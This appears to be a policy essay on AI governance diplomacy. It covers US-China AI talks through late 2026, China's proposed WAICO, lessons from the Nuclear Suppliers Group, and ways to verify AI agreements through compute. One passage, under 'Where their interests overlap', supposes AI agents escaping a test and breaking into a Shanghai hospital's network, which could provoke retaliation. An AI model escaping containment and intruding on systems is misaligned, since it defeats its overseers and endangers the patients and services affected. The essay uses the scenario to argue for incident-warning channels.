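Biden and Xi went further in Lima that November, affirming that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that promise on its own, but China had not. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine make the decision, so both gave up little by making the promise. It also didn't cover uses of AI earlier in a crisis, such as interpreting radar data or recommending a target.

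| Meeting | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials | An exchange of complaints and views |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Busan, October 2025 | Trump and Xi | A trade truce, with no agreement on AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | A plan for an AI safety protocol |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
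| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the American side |

Trump's administration started new talks under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also negotiates with China on trade, rather than resuming the Geneva talks. During the Beijing summit, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a safety protocol and could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Officials held the first round in September as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

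Handling AI through trade talks lets the two countries rely on officials who already know each other and meet often, and lets one side offer a tariff cut in return for a concession on AI. But a breakdown over trade could end the AI talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### What came of the Washington and Shenzhen summits

After Xi's state visit in September, the two governments published slightly different accounts of their agreement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while China announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text did not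 use the term. Trump uses it for all AI, but researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. Any rules for "SI incidents" would have to specify which meaning applies.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC) in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump can reject global rules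 and still accept some coordination, such as a warning channel between governments, because such a channel puts no duty on American companies.

Bessent announced a further agreement in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to be involved in every drone strike, while the second would allow a commander to launch an operation and leave the drones to choose their own targets. Bessent cited no written text, and Xi's remark about human control, as Xinhua reported it, concerned AI in general.

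That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Trump administration apparently finds it easier to accept a loosely worded promise to one rival than a treaty with many states.

The timetable is just as loose. Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and they expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 in Miami in December. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, discussed what the dialogue should take up next, and Caixin's editors still listed the next round as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round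 had taken place.

### China's action plan and its new organisation

China is also building its own institution. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point action plan for governing AI and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan includes points on computing infrastructure, data, technical standards, energy use and safety. Its principles include respect for sovereignty, development, and "safety and controllability". WAICO's stated purpose is to give more countries access to AI and help them develop the skills to use it.

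Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement at a July 2026 conference to establish WAICO, which is open to any sovereign state. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency published a plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, built their index of priorities by scoring how strongly each body's public documents stressed seven principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Safety and rights count against the total, so a text that fully stressed sovereignty, development, openness and safety, but not rights, would score 3 − 1 = 2. They rated breadth of membership separately, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to all.

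They conclude that only WAICO and a Chinese declaration from 2023 combine open membership with a focus on sovereignty and development. That conclusion depends on the cutoff chosen, since UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is just as open and scores +1.0, compared with +2.0 for WAICO and +1.5 for the declaration. WAICO would be unusual because it would be a standing organisation devoted to AI, while UNESCO's text is a recommendation from a body with many other tasks.

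In June 2026 Guey and colleagues found that WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no defined budget or decision rules. If members decide by consensus, any of them can block a decision, as Russia did in the weapons talks. If they vote, China could lose, though hosting the staff and paying most of the bills would still give it much influence over the agenda.

### What each side suspects

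Chinese officials say American-led groups divide the world. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for international cooperation on AI and rejected political divisions, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, makes the argument at greater length. It calls export controls "zero-sum" thinking that has failed to stop AI from spreading and has made countries less willing to cooperate on safety, and it proposes a framework centred on the UN. As the main target of the controls, China has an obvious interest in this argument, but so do many countries that have no say in them.

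Western governments and analysts suspect that China wants to win over developing countries and spread rules that favour state control. Chinese law requires public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so "respect for sovereignty" would also protect a government's power to censor. WAICO members that cannot afford their own AI specialists may still find Chinese training useful, whatever China's motives.

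Bessent said the bilateral talks were possible because the United States was ahead. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared falling behind, according to Asia Times (2026). These explanations may do little harm, since they let both governments present the talks at home as a sign of strength.

### Where their interests overlap

Governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each gains by keeping it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it is easy to imagine an American company's AI agents escaping from a test and breaking into the network of a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. Both countries would benefit if the United States quickly told China that it was an accident.

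The warning has to be believable, though, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. American officials could support their account by handing over the agents' logs, but the logs might reveal what the model can do and which software flaws it used. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Officials who have dealt with each other for years have some basis for judging whether a message is honest.

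Analysts on both sides expect or want the talks to begin with definitions. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected the two governments to start with basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for them to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. According to the article, Chinese negotiators left such details for November because they ran short of time in September. Abiri more ambitiously proposes that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

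Both governments also want to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and criminals, since neither gains if a private group can design a pathogen or shut down a bank. But China would have to give up more in a deal. Its leading developers publish their models' weights, and the best of these models are only months behind the best closed ones. Washington would probably ask Beijing to stop companies from publishing the most capable models. Chinese officials could see that as an attempt to take away their companies' main appeal abroad, and it would conflict with China's offer to share AI with poorer countries.

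### Obstacles to a stronger agreement

Neither government can easily check what the other tells it. If Washington reports no serious accidents through the channel for a year, Beijing will not know whether American companies had none or Washington chose not to report them. Washington might not know either, because Trump's June order relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. A promise to involve humans in military decisions is even harder to check, because someone who sees a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved it.

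Competition also limits what the two countries will share. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. An official who holds that view will be reluctant to share a testing method that could also help a Chinese developer improve its models.

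The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump leaves office in January 2029, and the Geneva talks did not continue after the last change of president. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make the new stability last. But so far, officials have held only one publicly confirmed round of talks on AI under Trump.

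Involving American states could help talks continue despite turnover in the federal government. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might move slowly but that California could go first and build trust. California already requires large developers to report critical incidents, so it has information worth sharing. But it cannot make a treaty with China, and the federal government would probably object if it passed sensitive reports to Beijing.

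### Europe's place

An agreement between the United States and China could make wider rules easier to negotiate. American officials often argue that limits on AI would let China get ahead, and that argument would be much weaker if China had accepted the same limits. Other governments could then copy the text of the agreement.

Climate policy followed this course. Barack Obama and Xi announced their countries' emissions plans together in November 2014, and 13 months later nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement. The agreement lets each country set its own target, an approach favoured by the leaders of the two largest emitters, whereas the EU had wanted legally binding targets. The United States has since withdrawn from the agreement twice, both times under Trump.

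The same could happen with AI. If Washington and Beijing defined "frontier model" more narrowly than the AI Act defines models with systemic risk, developers would press the EU to adopt the narrower definition. If they agreed to stop companies from publishing the most capable models, European firms and universities that build on those models would lose access to future versions without a say in the decision. Europeans also have reason to doubt that Washington would consult them, since news of its attempt to keep new models from British testers came in the week of Xi's state visit.

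The EU would depend less on the United States and China for news of AI accidents, because it could keep the AI Act's reporting duties whatever the two countries agreed. Those duties apply to both American and Chinese developers.

European and Canadian leaders have sought their own roles. Mark Carney has held talks with Xi, Andy Burnham has offered to act as a broker, and the European Commission has pushed for a global pact. These efforts are not only reactions to the bilateral talks, since Carney proposed his technology board before the September summit.

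The EU could also help with verification, since Li's surveys suggest that the American and Chinese publics would accept it in that role more readily than they would accept each other's officials. Beijing would have to be convinced that European inspectors were independent of Washington, and Washington would have to let them see technology that it has recently tried to keep from its allies.

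## What has made technology agreements between distrustful governments last

The United States and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, when each had thousands of nuclear weapons for use against the other. Members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear technology. The group has no founding treaty, and its members once went more than thirteen years without a full meeting. The rules stayed in use throughout because each government applied them through its own export licences.

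### How rival suppliers came to agree

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a Canadian reactor that ran on American heavy water. It had promised both countries that it would use their exports only for peaceful purposes. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) required suppliers to put nuclear exports under safeguards, meaning inspections and audits by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the treaty did not specifically cover know-how, and France, a major supplier, had refused to sign it.

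Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, decided on 2 August 1974 to approach other nuclear suppliers, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). A week later President Richard Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal. The effort continued because Kissinger and his advisers kept their posts under Gerald Ford. They chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference, and by December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to come.

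France was harder to persuade, and West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. French officials feared being isolated in the group and appearing to belong to a cartel of nuclear "haves". Kissinger promised them that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and meet in confidence. The seven governments first met in London in April 1975.

The promise about contracts mattered because two American allies were selling the technology that most worried the US government. France had agreed to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. West Germany was about to sell Brazil reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Americans asked for a delay until suppliers had discussed common rules. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the West German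 government replied that it was pessimistic about reaching any. *From Bonn with Love*, a study of the West German archives, finds that the government also wanted the deal to strengthen its coalition, help its nuclear industry and make a German enrichment method commercially viable.

Rathbun's argument that trust comes before institutions fits this case poorly. The founders had little trust in one another, but none of them wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and the consensus rule assured France that nobody could force it into anything. Rathbun could rightly reply that a small club of exporters requires far less of its members than the security institutions he studied, but most of the AI arrangements governments are now discussing also require little.

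### Rules that outlasted the meetings

The suppliers agreed on guidelines in November 1975, and the IAEA published them in February 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments. A buyer had to protect its nuclear material from theft, accept safeguards on any item from a "trigger list" of nuclear goods, and promise not to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines were "common policies" that each government would carry out under its own law, so no parliament had to ratify them. France had refused from the start to create a formal institution.

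The members could not agree on full-scope safeguards, which would have required a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. Under the guidelines, if a country imported one reactor and built another itself, inspectors could visit only the imported one. In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed full-scope safeguards, and most delegations supported the proposal but France did not, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of British government papers.

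When the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in November 1976, days after Jimmy Carter won the presidency, the American delegates could neither propose nor accept anything until the new administration took office, as Nonproarchive's *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023) reports. Carter then reversed Kissinger's policy of not pressing France on full-scope safeguards and tried to stop the French and West German nuclear sales. France canceled its sale to Pakistan but soon opposed further meetings of the group, and Carter's officials turned to a separate international study of nuclear fuel. After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

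Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to show the consequences of that gap. By 1976 Britain had signs that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices with ordinary industrial uses that can also power centrifuges for enriching uranium. The guidelines did not cover such dual-use goods, so Britain had to ask other manufacturing countries one by one to stop selling them, and the resulting controls were slow and uneven. Stewart thinks a functioning group would probably have coordinated these controls. That may be too optimistic, because British officials were wary of discussing Pakistan with the Soviet Union, a member of the group.

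The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme revived the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and France's decision to join the NPT removed the main obstacle to stricter rules. In 1992 the members adopted full-scope safeguards and a list of dual-use goods. They also began to meet every year and to tell one another when they refused an export licence, so that a buyer turned away by one supplier could not simply go to the next.

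The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from seven members to 48, and its rules have spread beyond the group. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to control exports that could help spread nuclear weapons, and governments outside the group can copy its lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reports that in 2025 its members changed the temperature range for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it. Even this small change needed the agreement of Russia, China, the United States and most of Europe in the fourth year of the war in Ukraine.

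### The exemption for India

The United States started the Nuclear Suppliers Group because of India's nuclear test, but later persuaded it to exempt India from its 1992 rule. That rule had cut India off from most nuclear trade because India had not joined the NPT or opened all its facilities to inspectors. The group granted the waiver in September 2008. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest but gave way after three days of American pressure, and one diplomat said the decision met with "complete silence".

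Supporters argued that the waiver would bring more Indian reactors under inspection and draw India closer to the system. Critics answered that India got the benefits of the NPT without its obligations. India repeated its promise not to test again, but the waiver does not automatically end trade if India tests. The group decides by consensus, so any one member could block a decision to cut India off.

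The Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggests that the consensus rule may deter attempts to weaken the guidelines, but it did not stop their most powerful supporter, the United States, from securing a waiver for India in 2008. The policy had support from both American parties. George W. Bush, a Republican, proposed the waiver, and a Democratic-controlled Congress then approved nuclear trade with India by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

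### Why states leave agreements, and what it costs them

States rarely withdraw formally from agreements. Between 1945 and 2010, they ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and withdrew on their own only 572 times, about once for every 130 ratifications. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. It finds that governments often leave to force changes in the organisation, that leaving harms the governments that do it, and that many exits are temporary.

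A 2019 study by the same two researchers, covering 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945, found that nationalism at home had not been the main driver. Withdrawals were more closely linked to geopolitics, such as a growing gap between a state's foreign policy preferences and those of other members, or the earlier departure of other members. However, the 488 exits since 1914 average only about four a year, and the Trump administration has announced withdrawals from dozens of bodies at once, so findings from the older record may not apply to them.

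International organisations usually survive a member's departure. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used hazard models and data from 1815 to 2014 to estimate how withdrawals affect the chance that an organisation will end. A single departure could make no difference, but several raised the risk. The departure of a region's dominant state could lead to reform or bring members back. This is mildly encouraging for Canada and Britain if they set up an AI board without the United States. However, the study concerns regional powers, none of which dominated its field as the United States dominates AI.

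These figures miss arrangements that stop working without anyone withdrawing, as the Trade and Technology Council did. In 2018, the political scientist Julia Gray looked for such cases among international economic organisations. She judged about 52 percent functioning and 10 percent dead. The other 38 percent were "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations that were more independent and better placed to attract good staff tended to do better.

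Schmidt (2023) argues in *Damaged Relations* that when a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members become less willing to cooperate with it, and that this reluctance can spread to other subjects if the departure harms those members a lot. His wider research finds that members reform the abandoned treaty faster but find it harder to reform other treaties.

Withdrawing from an agreement can also reduce support for it at home, which makes rejoining harder. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports that Republican support for the Paris climate agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower in late February 2025 than before Trump withdrew.

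### Designs that require less trust

Governments that doubt each other can start with small commitments that are easy to reverse. The European Parliament took this approach to the Turnberry trade deal in 2026. Its conditions include an end date of December 2029 and suspension if the United States does not carry out its side by the end of 2026, according to *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. These terms limit what Europe can lose, but they also require each side to keep deciding to continue, whereas the data framework stays in force unless someone ends it. A small step also reveals little about a partner's intentions, because a government planning to cheat later could easily take it too.

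A notice period gives partners time to prepare for a departure and sometimes gives voters time to prevent it. In July 2020 Trump gave the required year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. Joe Biden won that autumn's election and cancelled the withdrawal when he took office. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, but that notice period ended three years before the end of his term. A notice period would have to be about as long as a presidential term to guarantee an election before the withdrawal took effect, and few governments would accept that.

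A duty written into domestic law continues even when diplomats stop meeting. In 1978, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's meetings were ending, Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports. By 1992 a majority of the group's members had adopted some version of the rule, so agreeing on a common one was fairly easy. The duty lasts only as long as legislators support the law, and Congress later made an exception for India.

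Regular contact between specialists helps officials notice when a rule no longer fits the technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now holds separate meetings for technical experts, for licensing and enforcement officials, and for exchanging information. The AI safety institutes work similarly. But specialists cannot settle a dispute that depends on national policy. Officials discussed full-scope safeguards for years before a change in French policy made agreement possible.

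### What governments can check about AI

Verification means checking, through inspections, data or technical means, that a party is doing what it agreed to. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with computing power, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could require reports on how data centres are used and approve some models in advance. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would monitor these national rules.

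A rough calculation shows why size helps. Suppose that states agree to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. With 100,000 chips the run would take

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

A site with that many chips uses roughly as much electricity as a small city. With 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take about eight years.

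But if better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, the hidden site could do it in under ten months. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes this objection, noting that computing power is only one ingredient of AI and that knowledge, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. Members of an agreement based on computing power would therefore need to lower its threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

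In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Using several methods would make cheating harder, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment.

| Promise | How others could check it | Prospects at the end of 2026 |
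|---|---|---|
| Declare very large data centres | Satellite images, building permits, electricity use | Good |
| Keep exported chips in the declared country | Software that estimates a chip's location | Partial; Nvidia has developed it, but as an option for customers |
| Limit the size of training runs | Secure chips or attached monitoring devices | Poor until engineers have built and tested them |
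| Test a model before release | Outside testers with access | Good if the developer cooperates |
| Avoid risky uses of a model inside the company | Interviews, records, whistleblowers | Poor |

Governments could therefore verify an agreement to declare large data centres long before they could verify one about what happens inside them. The most useful checks would also be the most intrusive. An inspector who can confirm what a model was trained to do may learn enough to help a competitor. The US government has recently objected even to British testers seeing new American models first.

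### Partners below the federal government

European officials who cannot get an agreement from the White House can work with American states. The EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022, and California's privacy agency signed a cooperation agreement with its French counterpart in 2024. California matters most for AI because the leading American developers are based there. If the EU and California used the same categories for the incidents that developers must report, companies could file similar reports with both, and regulators could compare them.

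California has kept its market for carbon emission permits linked with Québec's despite federal opposition. Since the link began in 2014, companies in either place have been able to use permits from both. The first Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that California was conducting its own foreign policy, and lost in federal court the next year. The link did not need a treaty because each government could run its market under its own law.

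Such links are less secure for AI, because Congress can override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Even if those laws survive, California cannot stop the Commerce Department from restricting exports of a model.

Members of the European Parliament and of Congress also meet regularly, in a dialogue that began in 1999. They cannot negotiate for their governments, but they can find out which proposals would pass on the other side, which would reduce uncertainty about what Putnam calls win-sets. These contacts will be more useful from January 2027, when different parties will control Congress and the presidency.

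### Where policy already overlaps

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have reached similar conclusions about child safety and Google's app store without an agreement. Scott compares Meta's recent settlement over social media in California with the European Commission's findings against Meta and TikTok. These overlaps may last because they don't depend on cooperation: each side acts under its own law against conduct its own voters dislike. A joint announcement could do harm if it made the policy look like a concession to foreigners.

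Neither the EU nor the United States can solve the problem of access to electronic evidence alone. Suppose a prosecutor in Lyon needs messages held by an American email company. Since 18 August 2026 an EU regulation has let her send an order directly to the company, instead of going through the US government. But American law generally forbids the company to give the content of messages to a foreign government. An American investigator can face the reverse problem, because under EU law a foreign court order alone does not justify handing over Europeans' data.

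An agreement could lift both restrictions for requests that met certain standards. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), by Mark Scott, draws on workshops with officials, companies and researchers. Participants said talks had made substantial progress before the American administration changed in 2025 but were now frozen. They thought the remaining technical gaps could be closed and blamed politics for the delay. Europe was not ready either. In March the Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states that had not fully adopted the accompanying national laws. Ireland, where most of the big American technology companies have their European base, passed its law only in July.

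Britain already has an agreement of this kind with the United States. A workshop participant called it heavily used and highly valuable, but not the "silver bullet" its negotiators had expected. Limits that looked minor on paper, including one on investigating the other country's nationals, have caused more trouble in practice. Even so, British investigators can use it now, while their EU colleagues are still waiting for a broader agreement.

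### Proposals for a transatlantic agenda

Three research institutes have suggested ways to cooperate while trust is low, and they disagree mainly about how much to expect from Washington. Blockmans (2026), in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, written for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, proposes "selective technological sovereignty". The EU would reduce its most dangerous dependencies but keep working with the United States on AI safety, chip supply, cybersecurity and research, and the two sides would not need the same regulations. Blockmans also wants the EU to use its market power selectively, because overuse could raise costs for European companies and provoke retaliation.

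The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank to which DFRLab belongs, has addressed both sides. Scott and Pan advise the United States to include allied chips, models and equipment in the AI products it offers allies, instead of offering a purely American set. They also want Washington to agree on contingency plans with allies and give them better assurances that services will continue during a political dispute. Those assurances would address the fear that the June order created, and they would be more credible if a contract or law imposed penalties for breaking them.

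DFRLab is more cautious and gives priority to work that does not require trust. It recommends that technical talks on electronic evidence continue without waiting for a political breakthrough, and that small groups of countries buy computing capacity together. It also wants the Commission to publish how often American companies refuse European evidence orders because of US law, so that negotiators can judge the harm done by not having an agreement. The paper recommends requiring European ownership only for the most sensitive systems. Microsoft, which could benefit from that limit, supported the paper and took part in the workshops.

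The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's foreign policy think tank, expects distrust to last. In *Facing the facts*, Spatafora argues that Europe needs both tactical steps to manage its relationship with Washington and the ability to defend its interests without it. EUISS's *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026) adds that greater European autonomy requires partners elsewhere. More partners would reduce the damage from any single dispute, but few could replace American AI models or chips.

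Officials may already be rebuilding one channel between the EU and the United States. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026) report in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* that the Commission said in April it was discussing a new dialogue with Washington on digital technologies and markets. The new dialogue could lapse as the old council did unless technical staff met on a fixed schedule and had a task that both governments needed done.

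### Whether Europe should reduce its dependence first

Some Europeans think any agenda with Washington should wait until Europe is less dependent on American technology. They argue, in part, that a government whose hospitals and ministries run on its partner's software may have to accept bad terms that a less dependent government could refuse. *The path to digital autonomy*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German foundation close to the Greens, cites the case of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost access to Microsoft services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself.

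Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who once worked for Meta, goes further. The Atlantic Council quotes her as saying the EU should try to push American technology companies out of its market.

But waiting would take a long time. Blablová and colleagues found that nearly every European AI infrastructure project uses Nvidia hardware and that American investors provide the largest share of foreign money for new data centres. *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*, from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), warns that splitting the two technology industries would make each side spend heavily on recreating what the other already has. The United States also depends on Europe, since two European companies dominate the American market for mobile network radio equipment. Europe could build alternatives for its most sensitive systems and still negotiate about the rest, and those negotiations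 would probably go better once the alternatives existed.

Americans object that European policy is aimed at their companies. ITIF's *Why the EU's International Digital Strategy Should Prioritize Repairing Transatlantic Cooperation* (2025) argues that exporting regulation cannot make up for Europe's weakness in innovation and production. When the Commission first named the companies subject to the Digital Markets Act in 2023, five of the six were American. But American officials have pursued some of the same companies over similar conduct.

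The complaint is stronger against the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. DFRLab describes four levels of assurance for cloud services, the highest of which requires full EU ownership and control. An American company could not meet that requirement however well it protected its customers' data. Europeans can defend the rule for military or intelligence systems, since an American owner must obey American law wherever the data is stored, but it would be much harder to defend for a system that handles a city's parking permits.

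Washington has answered such rules with threats that strengthen the European case for independence. In August 2025, Trump threatened countries that regulate American technology companies with restrictions on chip exports as well as tariffs, according to CSIS's *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*. A European minister deciding whether to buy an American cloud service now has to consider that fining an unrelated American company could put their country's chip supply at risk.
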